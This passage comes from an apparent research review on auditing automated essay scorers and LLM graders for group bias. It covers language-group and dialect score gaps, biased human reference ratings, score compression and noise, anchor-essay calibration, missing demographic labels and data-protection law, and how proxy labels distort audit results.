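The errors, however, went in different directions. Within the same band, Gemma gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher scores on average than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The difference was 0.33 points for medium-band essays, 0.30 for high-band essays and 0.21 for low-band essays. Gemma rated 66% of the East Asian speakers' low-band essays as low but only 48% of the European speakers', and it rated nearly all the others as medium.

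The mix of language groups in the training essays doesn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote nearly the same number of these essays (56 and 52), yet Gemma scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed offers two explanations. Gemma's scores may reflect habits of phrasing or organisation that come from a writer's first language and have little to do with quality. Or the European speakers may write better than the East Asian speakers in the same band, which is possible because a band covers a full point, so a high-band essay could deserve a 4 or a 5.

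Gayed's figures support the second explanation to some extent. Within each band, Gemma tended to score a language group higher if human raters had put a larger share of that group's essays in the high band. Ranking the 11 languages by that share and by Gemma's within-band scores gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about .96. This would happen if the stronger groups' essays were nearer the top of each band, or if rater noise had put some of their better essays in too low a band.

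But these effects probably don't explain the whole difference. If each region's scores follow a bell curve and two TOEFL raters correlate at .70, as ETS found, the two effects together would produce a difference of about 0.17 points in the medium band, roughly half of what Gayed observed. This estimate is rough, and the exact human scores would allow a much better one.

Gayed notes that Liu, Qi and Lu found something similar in 2025 with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. It gave higher scores than human raters did to all four language groups they tested, and the gap was largest for German speakers (SMD +0.29). Both studies used essays from the same TOEFL collection, so the essays may partly explain why the results agree.

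The best recent evidence on dialect from student answers is *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, 2025), which found no statistically significant effect on scores. The study used 394 real answers to mathematics questions, each containing a grammatical feature of African American Language, such as "The problems was hard". GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 4, both as written and with that feature changed to standard English. The original versions scored 0.02 points lower on average (p = .713).

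The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to +0.09 points, so the true effect could be zero or, at worst, a penalty of about 0.15 standard deviations. The test was also mild, because the researchers changed only one feature per answer and left other dialect grammar and spelling mistakes in most copies. At least one correction seems to have reversed the meaning. A student wrote "no one can't pay no more than 12$", meaning that nobody can pay more, and the corrected copy said that anyone can.

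The wording of the prompt made much more difference. When Siedahmed and colleagues told GPT-4o not to penalise the dialect, scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the copies. They suggest that the instruction may have reduced a penalty on the remaining dialect features. But the new prompt also dropped the requirement of a complete explanation for the top score, which could have raised everyone's marks. In earlier essay experiments that they summarise, GPT-4 did penalise dialect grammar, though slightly less than human raters did.

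*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, a June 2026 study of essays from a French proficiency test, also found mostly null results. None of the three measures that Loukina and colleagues proposed showed a bias by gender, language or writing task in the main sample. Some differences appeared among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly, where the language that test-takers normally used explained up to 20% of the variation in one model's squared errors. The paper calls this a small bias, which seems to understate it, but when raters disagree it is hard to tell whether the machine or the human score is wrong.

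### How large and how consistent the differences are

Apart from e-rater's scores for essays from mainland China, most of the differences are modest, around 0.2 points or less on scales of about six points. The differences Gayed found are somewhat larger, but they may partly reflect real differences in writing. Even small differences could matter to a student near a pass mark, and Kwako and Ormerod point out that on a school-leaving exam they could stop some students from graduating.

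A programme can also overlook group failures even when it has the figures for each group. In 2024, the Texas Education Agency's scoring of one grade 10 question fell short for boys and emergent bilingual students. The agency still concluded that its scoring that year was fair overall, and noted that every question had met its criteria on the full sample.

The direction of the differences varies, most clearly for East Asian and Asian American writers. Besides the cases above, The Hechinger Report mentions an engine from a 2021 competition that used BERT, an older language model, to score answers on a reading test.

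| Engine | Writers | How the machine's scores differed |
|---|---|---|
| e-rater, GRE issue essays | Mainland China | 0.45 points above human raters |
| e-rater, TOEFL | China, Hong Kong, Korea, Taiwan | Above human raters |
| IntelliMetric, GMAT | Asian Americans | No significant difference from matched white test-takers |
| BERT engine, reading answers | Asian Americans | Above human raters |
| XLNet, school essays | Asian and Pacific Islander students | 0.07 standard deviations above white students with the same human score (not significant) |
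| GPT-4o, school essays | Asian Americans | About 0.2 points below human raters, after allowing for its general severity |
| Gemma 3, TOEFL | Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers | 0.2 to 0.3 points below European speakers in the same band |

The table shows that group differences depend on the scoring engine as well as the writers. XLNet and GPT-4o scored essays from the same collection, and their differences went in opposite directions. The audits don't establish that older engines favoured these writers and newer language models penalise them, because only two involve recent models and the groups are not the same, since many Asian Americans are native English speakers.

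The results are more consistent for Black test-takers. e-rater scored them lower than human raters did on GRE argument essays, and XLNet and IntelliMetric also scored them slightly lower. GPT-4o scored Black and white students lower than human raters did by about the same amount. None of these audits found an engine that clearly favoured Black writers over white ones. Differences between women and men were tiny or absent.

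Many of these audits come from organisations with an interest in the result, including ETS, Cambium and the GMAT's owner. But ETS has published unfavourable findings about its own engine, which makes its null results for other groups more credible.

An audit that finds no problems with one engine is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both score the same kind of writing. The same caution applies to AI developers, because many model graders are prompted or fine-tuned language models like GPT-4o and Gemma. To learn whether such a grader scores groups differently, developers will probably have to audit that grader on the texts it will score.

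## When a difference from human scores is an error

Several essay audits did not establish whether the human or the machine score was wrong. Gemma's higher scores for German speakers may have been partly deserved, for example, and ETS researchers considered whether errors by e-rater or by the human raters explained some of the differences between their scores. A testing programme can often accept this uncertainty, because it already reports human scores and mainly wants its engine to reproduce them.

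AI developers have less reason to treat human scores as the standard than developers of automated essay scoring do. The people who rate model outputs may share a bias, and other people might have rated the same outputs differently. A machine's scores can also be spread differently across the rating scale than people's scores are, which changes the gap between groups even if no cue about group membership affects its scores.

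### Biased human raters

Suppose human raters score chatbot answers in African American Language 0.3 points lower than equally good answers in standard English. An AI grader that copies the raters has a gap change of zero and passes the audit, while one that correctly scores both kinds of answer the same has a gap change of −0.3 and fails.

In the earlier essay-scoring experiments that Siedahmed and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 penalised dialect grammar slightly less than human raters did. An audit against those raters would have made GPT-4 appear to favour dialect writers, even though both penalised them. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the more general point in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that a difference between an LLM judge and people may reflect a bias in the judge, a bias in the people, or neither.

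Testing specialists can correct some faults in human ratings with a many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol fitted to LLM ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied such a model to human ratings of AI-written summaries. They argue that AI developers need these corrections more than testing companies do. Testing companies have large pools of trained raters, many of them experienced. AI developers often recruit raters through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, so a few unusual raters can have a large effect on the scores.

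Their model treats each score as the result of the output's quality, the difficulty of the criterion, the rater's severity and a threshold for each step up the scale. It estimates the thresholds separately for each rater, which reveals raters who avoid the ends of the scale. Unlike Sachdeva and Boudol's version, it has no term for groups.

The model can separate a rater's harshness from an output's poor quality only if raters score some of the same outputs. Suppose Ann and Ben both score the same 50 answers, and Ben's scores are a point lower on average. Ann alone then scores the remaining answers from chatbot 1, which average 5.0, and Ben alone scores those from chatbot 2, which average 4.5. Adding a point to correct for Ben's harshness raises chatbot 2's average to roughly 5.5, ahead of chatbot 1. Without the 50 shared answers, nobody could tell whether Ben was harsh or chatbot 2 was worse.

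Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used ratings published by OpenAI, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI models. T5 had the best raw averages of the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of them had received many of its scores from an unusually harsh rater who kept to the middle of the scale.

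The new ranking is less certain than it may seem, and the researchers call their study a proof of concept. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every model's average by about the same amount. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately to each source's summaries because they could not estimate one model for all the sources, and separate fits do not automatically share a zero point.

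The method could still help a group audit. If a harsh rater happens to score most of one group's texts, the human scores will show a gap unrelated to quality, and the Rasch model can remove it. But if all 15 raters took half a point off every answer in dialect, the model would give those answers lower estimates of quality, because the ratings alone can't distinguish a shared bias from a real difference. To detect that bias, an auditor needs other evidence, such as questions with known answers, matched pairs, or ratings from people who speak the dialect.

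Supporters of the audit could accept all of this and reply that a flawed reference still shows what the machine adds. The arithmetic supports them:

machine gap − true gap = (machine gap − human gap) + (human gap − true gap)

The first bracket is the gap change. If the raters exaggerate a gap by 0.3 points and the machine adds another 0.2, the audit measures the 0.2 even if nobody knows about the 0.3. A testing programme that is about to replace its raters needs this number because it shows how the switch will affect each group's scores.

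The reply is weaker for model outputs. Nobody would have paid people to score all 10,000 chatbot answers, so there are no established human results to preserve, and the total error of 0.5 carries through to the leaderboard or the next model's training. A gap change of zero is therefore not very reassuring, but a large change is still worth investigating because it shows that people and the grader score the two groups' texts differently, though not which is wrong.

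### Whose ratings a grader matches

For a question such as how offensive a comment is, there may be only different people's ratings and no true gap. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whose ratings language models match most closely. The study used 7,210 English texts. On five-point scales, 971 people had rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. The raters had also reported their gender, age, race and education.

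The researchers gave the texts to 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and 12 were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow requests. For each text, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers and compared these probabilities with the ratings from each group of people:

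similarity = 1 − (distance / 4)

The distance is the average number of scale points that ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so similarity runs from 0 to 1.

Two groups can have the same average rating and still disagree. Four men rated one comment about abortion laws 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the distance between the two sets of ratings is one point, which gives a similarity of 0.75.

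When the prompt didn't mention a group, the models' scores were closest to those of white and college-educated raters overall. All the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones were closer to white raters than to Black or Asian raters. The average gap between similarity to white raters and similarity to Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, or about 0.36 and 0.19 points of distance. The same gap between men and women was less than 0.01.

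The sizes of these gaps are partly an artefact, because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater. Suppose half of a group would rate a comment 2 and half would rate it 3, and a model predicts exactly that. The model scores a perfect 1 when compared with many raters from the group, but 0.875 when compared with just one. That loss of 0.125 is larger than the 0.089 gap, even though the model's prediction is correct.

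Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text. The gaps for base models shrank a lot, and a few reversed. The gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but all of these models stayed closer to white raters than to Black raters. The result for education is less consistent. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models came closest to raters with a high school education or less.

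The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a group, for instance as a Black person. This made 10 of the 11 base models more similar to the groups they were supposed to represent. It helped five instruction-tuned models, hurt five and left two unchanged. Averaged over the three tasks, instruction-tuned models moved closer to white people and men but further from Black people, Asian people and women. The largest loss of similarity for a single characteristic was 0.033, for Black raters.

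Most of the harm came from offensiveness ratings, where similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074. The table shows, in points on the five-point scale, how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from everyone's average and how far instruction-tuned models' ratings moved when told to answer as that group.

| Group | Real difference from everyone's average | Change in the models' ratings |
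|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and produced one for women that the human ratings don't show. For Black raters, the models' ratings rose by 0.32 points, about 0.11 more than the real difference. Their similarity to Black raters' scores fell by 0.074, which equals about 0.30 points of distance, so nearly all of the increase moved them further from those scores. This apparently happened because the models had rated the comments as too offensive to begin with.

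On politeness, the opposite happened. The models started well below the human average, and most instructions to answer as a group raised their ratings. This tended to improve similarity even when the group didn't rate emails as more polite than other people did. Only five of the 11 group descriptions moved the ratings in the right direction. Simulated raters therefore seem a poor substitute for recruiting people from a group.

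*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) tested two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on five datasets of offensive language with about 220,000 ratings. With each group's ratings averaged, the only difference between groups that appeared in all five datasets was that the models agreed more closely with white raters than with Black raters. Other differences appeared in only some datasets or even reversed. One of the five datasets also supplied the offensiveness and politeness ratings in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

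Alipour and colleagues also found that gender and ethnicity did little to explain whether a model matched a particular person's rating. A regression with only these characteristics scored 0.015 on a measure of fit where 0 means no explanatory power. The score rose to 0.213 when the researchers added how much people disagreed about the text, how readily the person called things offensive, and how closely the person agreed with their own group. This doesn't quite show that group matters little, because the researchers calculated the added variables from the same ratings that the regression was meant to explain. Also, if Black raters find more comments offensive, controlling for how readily a person does so removes part of the group difference.

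It would be sensible to calculate the gap change separately against each group's ratings. Suppose one panel rates jokes about immigrants 0.2 points more offensive than jokes about politicians, and another panel puts the difference at 0.6. A grader's gap of 0.9 would be too large by both panels' ratings, while a gap of 0.4 would be too large by the first panel's and too small by the second's.

### Texts with more than one right rating

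One person can also find two ratings reasonable for the same text. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater who is asked whether an answer is toxic and thinks either yes or no could be right. If the form allows only one answer, the rater has to pick one, and a language model may pick the other.

This can create a gap change between scorers who agree completely. Suppose people and a grader both find 10% of the posts in standard English ambiguous and 50% of the posts in a dialect, perhaps because a word can be an insult or a friendly greeting. They agree that all the other posts are harmless. People call an ambiguous post toxic 20% of the time, and the grader does so 80% of the time:

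| | Standard English posts called toxic | Dialect posts called toxic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Grader | 8% | 40% | 32 points |

The grader has widened the gap by 24 points. If the form had let both scorers tick every reasonable answer, they would have given identical responses. The extra 24 points could still do harm, because a filter that uses the grader would remove many more dialect posts. A rule for ambiguous posts would fix this, but retraining the grader to understand the dialect would not.

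Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people for every rating they consider reasonable. They separate three reasons why human ratings vary: people interpret the text differently, their attention lapses, or they have to choose between two reasonable answers. Their calculation assumes that everyone makes this choice the same way. A group audit would have to check that assumption, since one group of raters might choose the more favorable answer more often than another.

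The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. The LLM judge that best matched people's single answers performed as much as 31% worse than the judge the researchers would have chosen by comparing all reasonable answers. So a developer can pick the wrong grader before any group audit begins.

### Ceilings and compressed scores

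Suppose people score 100 texts from each of two groups on a five-point scale. The machine gives each text one point more than the raters did, up to the maximum of 5.

| Human score | Machine score | Texts from group A | Texts from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 20 |

The human scores average 4.2 for group A and 3.8 for group B, and the machine's average 4.8 and 4.6. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 even though the machine gives the same score to any two texts that humans scored the same. This happens because more of group A's texts were already at the top of the scale, where the machine could not raise their scores.

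Compression has the same effect. If a machine moves every score halfway towards 3, group A averages 3.6 and group B averages 3.4, and the gap is again 0.2. GPT-4o tends not to give school essays the top mark, and this compression may explain part of its extra deduction for Asian American students.

Model graders often fail to spread their scores out. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that LLM judges scoring one answer at a time give so many tied scores that they distinguish poorly between better and worse answers. Most of the 15 human raters in the summary study also gave 7 out of 7 very often, especially for accuracy and coherence. If raters give nearly everything a 7 and a machine separates the good summaries from the excellent ones, the machine's scores may show a real gap between groups that the human scores had hidden.

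Averages also don't show where on the scale a gap has changed. In the table above, the raters gave at least a 4 to 80% of group A's texts and 60% of group B's, while the machine gave at least a 4 to all of them. The raters gave the top score, 5, to 40% of group A's texts and 20% of group B's, and the machine gave it to 80% and 60%, so the gap at that score stayed at 20 percentage points. A developer who counts answers that score at least 4 would see the gap disappear, while one who counts only 5s would see no change.

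*Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) develops a method for a similar problem in survey answers about gun control. The method estimates changes in the share of people who choose each answer. The paper notes that an analysis with a single cutoff captures only one of several possible effects. A five-point scale has four cutoffs, and an auditor could report the change in the gap at each.

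Calculating an average also assumes that the points on a scale are at least in the right order. Sachdeva and Boudol found that this assumption failed for LLM ratings of dehumanisation, violence and genocide in social media comments. A comment should have to be more hateful to move a rating from "agree" to "strongly agree" than to move it up to "agree", but on these questions the steps were out of order. The LLMs still agreed well with one another about violence (.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so agreement doesn't show that a scale works. The usual fix is to merge neighbouring answers, and an auditor should probably do this before calculating any gap change.

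Comparing texts with the same human score solves the problem in the five-point example, because the machine gives both groups the same score in every row. A more flexible solution is the statistical model that Maia Polo and colleagues propose. It places each answer on a continuous scale of human preference, and then calculates where the LLM judge places it:

judge's position = b × human position + g × feature

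People and the judge each have their own cutoffs for turning a position into a score, so a judge that gives too many 5s has a lower cutoff for a 5. The value of g shows whether a feature of the answer, such as its length, shifts the judge's scores apart from these cutoffs. Maia Polo and colleagues tried the method on six LLM judges and two benchmarks, looking at features such as formatting and sentiment. A developer could add dialect. But if a judge gives good and excellent answers a 5 with equal certainty, no statistical model can recover the difference from its scores.

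### Noise in the human scores

As in essay scoring, comparing texts with the same human score can mislead if that score is noisy. *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli's audit of 12 LLMs, shows how much. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. On the Brazilian practice essays, which people had scored from 0 to 1,000, the LLMs averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth, so their scores look severely compressed.

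But noise alone would produce a similar pattern. The essays with the highest human scores include many that were rated too high by chance, and a second scorer, human or machine, will usually score those lower. Likewise, many of the essays with the lowest scores were rated too low by chance, and a second scorer will usually score them higher.

Sunkavalli therefore turned to four sets of American school essays that two trained raters had scored independently. The analysis sorted the essays by the first rater's score and measured the LLMs against the second rater's, because the first rater's chance errors don't affect the second rater's scores. Compression remained on two sets, was absent on the third, and reversed on the fourth, where the LLMs were relatively more generous to the better essays. The Brazilian figures are therefore upper limits, and a developer can't assume that a grader compresses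 scores on a new task.

The same method would help a group audit. Suppose that, among essays that the first rater gave a 3, true scores average 3.1 in group A and 2.9 in group B. A machine that tracked true scores perfectly would seem to favour group A by 0.2 points when compared with the first rater. But the second rater's scores for these essays would also average 3.1 and 2.9, so the difference would disappear when the machine was compared with the second rater. A machine that also compressed scores would still show a false difference, but a smaller one. This method requires two independent human scores for each text, and AI developers often collect only one.

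### What anchor essays can correct

Severity is easier to correct than noise. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the LLMs' average scores for the Brazilian essays ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). On the American essays, the two trained human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the LLMs' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

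An auditor can estimate an LLM's severity from anchor essays, a small sample that people have also scored, and then add or subtract the average difference from all its scores. The table shows the typical error on other essays, averaged over the 12 LLMs. (It is a root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.)

| Correction | Typical error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
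| Average difference, 10 anchor essays | 167 |
| Average difference, 30 anchor essays | 162 |
| Average difference, 100 anchor essays | 160 |
| Average difference and spread, 100 anchor essays | 154 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 10 to 30 anchor essays. The remaining error is large because each LLM also disagrees with the human scores on individual essays, and because the human scores are noisy. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had passing human scores but were originally failed by Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting the model with 100 anchor essays cut this to 10%, but it then passed another 16% that had failing human scores, so about a quarter of its decisions still disagreed with the human scores.

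Anchor essays can also detect and correct score shifts between model versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. In a school's records, that would look like a collapse in writing standards. Calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays removed almost all of the drop. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, while detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. A correction may not carry over to other tasks, though, because some LLMs became much harsher or more lenient when Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones.

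Adjusting the spread can undo compression, but neither correction removes a penalty on one group's texts. The study's essay collections include no information about the writers' groups, so Sunkavalli could not test for such a penalty.

A group audit would also need many more human scores. After calibration, an LLM's score for an essay still typically differed from the human score by about 160 points. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so the usual limit of .10 standard deviations is 18 points. If 100 anchor essays include 10 from a small group, that group's average difference has a standard error of about 50 points, which is far too large to detect an 18-point penalty. To estimate how much LLM scoring changes the gap between two groups to within 18 points, with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 600 human-scored essays from each group.

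## Auditing when group labels are missing or unreliable

An auditor needs group labels as well as several hundred human-scored texts per group. AI developers usually don't have these labels for their chatbot users, so they have to ask users for their group, guess it, or design a test that works without labels.

### What evaluation data record

Public chat logs contain very little about who wrote the prompts. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in return for sharing them. Users didn't need an account, and the researchers removed names, phone numbers and email addresses from the text. What they call "demographic data" consists of a country and state worked out from the IP address, a scrambled version of that address, and browser details such as the accepted languages. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*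 (2026) lists much the same fields for a larger release, WildChat-4.8M. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that researchers therefore lack a clear idea of the users' demographic make-up.

Other large collections record even less. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website that required no registration. Each record has an ID, the model's name, the text, an automatically detected language and the output of a moderation tool. On Arena, the website behind a well-known leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that the labels in Arena's 2025 release cover the language, the kind of task and whether the conversation involves code. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*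 (2026) notes that voting is voluntary, so the votes come from people who chose to use Arena and then to vote.

Paid or recruited raters are often few. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgements used in training come from a very small pool of people, some of whom work inside the organisation that builds the model. Zheng and colleagues count 143 people behind the 338,704 conversations in one of Anthropic's preference datasets. With so few people, even perfect group labels would allow only crude comparisons. Academic studies of LLM judges may not collect labels at all. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers recruited graduate students as raters and asked them for no identifying information, which protects their privacy but rules out comparison by group.

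A few datasets do record raters' groups. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about themselves, then had them talk to language models and rate the answers. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents safety ratings of chatbot conversations, each rated by many people. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) introduced DEMO, which combines five older datasets. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, which collected votes from 23,404 people sampled by place, age, ethnicity and politics.

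| Dataset | Contents | Information about people |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Conversations with ChatGPT | Prompt writers' country and state, browser details |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with 25 models | Detected language only |
| Arena, 2025 release | Votes between two models' answers | Detected language only |
| PRISM | Conversations with rated answers | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and more, for people who both wrote the prompts and rated the answers |
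| HUMAINE | Votes between two models | Raters' age, country, ethnicity and politics |
| DICES | Safety ratings of chatbot conversations | Raters' gender, race and age |
| DEMO | Ratings of tweets, Reddit comments, emails and other texts | Raters' gender, age, race and education |

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) describes the four datasets it uses as among the few in language research that include rater demographics. However, the documentation format in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) does have a field for this information.

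With the rater demographics in DICES or DEMO, an auditor can test whether a grader's scores are closer to one group's ratings than to another's. But to test whether the grader marks down answers to one group's prompts, the auditor needs to know who wrote the prompts. Of these datasets, PRISM is the clearest source of that information.

Even PRISM would need extra work to support an essay-style audit, because its participants rated answers to their own prompts. Suppose one group moves the rating slider five points higher than another for equally good answers. If a grader scores these answers equally, its gap between the groups would differ from the human gap by five points, but only because the groups use the slider differently. An auditor could avoid this by paying one panel to score answers to everyone's prompts. The panel would probably need to score new answers, since PRISM's are from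 late 2023 and the researchers told the models to keep them to about 50 words.

Some public essay datasets have no group labels. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, demonstrated a set of checks on 12,976 school essays that lacked the students' age, gender and ethnicity, so they compared essay topics instead. Their engine rated each essay high or low, and its agreement with human ratings on new essays ranged from 73% to 92% across topics. On one topic, the share of essays it rated high was 12 percentage points larger than the human raters' share, while on five of the eight topics the difference was under three points.

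A student would want to know that one topic gets more generous scores. But the result doesn't show how the engine scores girls or English learners, and Debelak and Ziegler warn against reading it as a substantive evaluation of fairness. They audited a property that the data happened to record, much as AI developers do when they test for a bias toward long answers.

### Asking people, and what the law allows

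The best group label is usually the one people give themselves. Kirk and colleagues offered a "Prefer not to say" option for every demographic question. They let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, then sorted the descriptions into categories by hand. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so paying all 1,500 cost roughly £16,000, a small sum for a company that trains language models.

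Demographic information that raters volunteer can mislead if the raters who give it differ from those who don't. Kirk and colleagues list earlier studies in which many raters gave none. Only 19 of 40 raters gave this information in a study by Ouyang and colleagues, and only 115 of 324 did in one by Ganguli and colleagues.

Suppose 30% of a group's members report their membership, and a grader scores their texts 0.05 standard deviations too low. It scores the other 70% too low by 0.20, perhaps because it marks down dialect and people who write in dialect are less willing to report their membership. An auditor relying on the reports would find a penalty of 0.05, when the average for the whole group is 0.155. The developer has machine scores for everyone, so it can partly check for this problem by comparing the scores of people who reported their membership or said they were not members with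 the scores of people who did not answer. A large difference would suggest that the two sets write differently.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies from processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Gender, age and first language are not on this list, but the ordinary data protection rules still cover them. The prohibition also applies to guessing people's ethnicity, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it extends to data that reveal such characteristics indirectly.

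The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias and cannot do so with other data, such as synthetic data. High-risk systems include software that grades students, but a grader that only ranks chatbots is probably not one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models.

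The United States has no general federal law on whether a chatbot company may ask users about their race or gender. Some states, including Virginia and Colorado, require consent before a company processes data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. A few laws require fairness audits for particular uses. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* mentions one, New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring and promotion tools. Neither EU nor US law appears to require that a grader of chatbot answers be audited for group differences.

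### Guessing people's groups

If an auditor can't ask people which group they belong to, they can use a proxy label, which is a guess based on a name, place, dialect or writing style. Analysts in the United States often estimate race from a surname and home address, using statistics on the racial makeup of people with that surname and of that neighbourhood. This method doesn't work for WildChat, which has no names and gives location only by state, an area too large to reveal much about one person's race.

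IP addresses are also poor evidence of who someone is. Before analysing WildChat-4.8M, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations, because many people were probably sharing them. The 3,099 removed addresses were about 0.2% of the total but accounted for about a fifth of all conversations. Country is still a reasonable label if the auditor wants to compare countries.

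A language model could guess the writer's group from the text, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In an ETS study, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) wanted extra training essays for groups that wrote few of the essays in the PERSUADE collection. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays with the same score, written by students of the same race or ethnicity, and asked each model to guess the group and then write new essays in the same style.

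GPT-4 tended to guess "Asian" and GPT-4o tended to guess "White", whichever group had written the example essays. The guesses were correct for about a third of the usable new essays (1,683 of 5,063 from GPT-4 and 1,865 of 5,498 from GPT-4o), which is better than the fifth expected from random guessing among the five categories. But each guess was based on five essays, and an auditor often has only one text per person. A smaller model that the researchers trained to predict race from single essays was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 44% for always guessing "White".

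Badola and colleagues then added the new essays to a scoring engine's training data and report that this reduced bias. The engine's SMDs, which had been between 0.14 and 0.17 for every group, fell to between −0.02 and 0.09. They fell whether the guesses had been right or wrong.

However, the original engine had scored all the groups too high by almost the same amount, so the new essays mainly corrected this overall error. The difference between the highest and lowest group SMD was 0.03 at the start and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards, so an audit of changes in the gaps between groups would have found no improvement.

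### How wrong labels distort an audit

Wrong labels usually make a group difference look smaller than it is. Suppose a share p of the texts labelled A really belong to group A, and so does a share q of the texts labelled B. Write a and b for the true average machine-minus-human differences in the two groups, so that the gap change is a − b. Each labelled group is a mixture, and the auditor observes

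[p × a + (1 − p) × b] − [q × a + (1 − q) × b] = (p − q) × (a − b)

With p = .8 and q = .2, a true gap change of 0.16 standard deviations appears as (.8 − .2) × 0.16, or 0.096, so a grader that should fail a limit of 0.10 passes. If the labels are unrelated to the true groups, as GPT-4's labels nearly would be, p equals q and the observed difference is zero for every grader, however biased.

An auditor who knows p and q can recover the true figure by dividing the observed one by p − q, here 0.096/0.6 = 0.16. To estimate p and q, the auditor needs a sample of people who have reported their real group, so proxy labels reduce the need for self-report but don't remove it.

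The sample must also have the same mix of groups as the audited texts. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of group A's texts but labels 10% of group B's texts as A. If the groups are the same size, p is .9, q is .1, and the observed difference is 80% of the true one. If only a tenth of the texts come from group A, half of the texts labelled A come from group B, and the observed difference is only about 49% of the true one, even though the classifier's error rates are the same.

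The formula also assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to grading errors within each group. The grader's average error should be the same for group A texts that the classifier labels correctly as for those it misses. Labels based on dialect can easily break this assumption, because the words that lead a classifier to label a text as African American Language may also lead the grader to mark it down.

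Suppose a grader scores 1,000 texts by Black writers, 400 of which contain dialect features, and 1,000 texts by white writers, none of which do. It scores the 400 dialect texts 0.4 standard deviations too low and the rest correctly, so Black writers' scores are 0.16 standard deviations too low on average. An auditor who groups the texts using a classifier that detects the dialect perfectly compares those 400 texts with the remaining 1,600 and observes a difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

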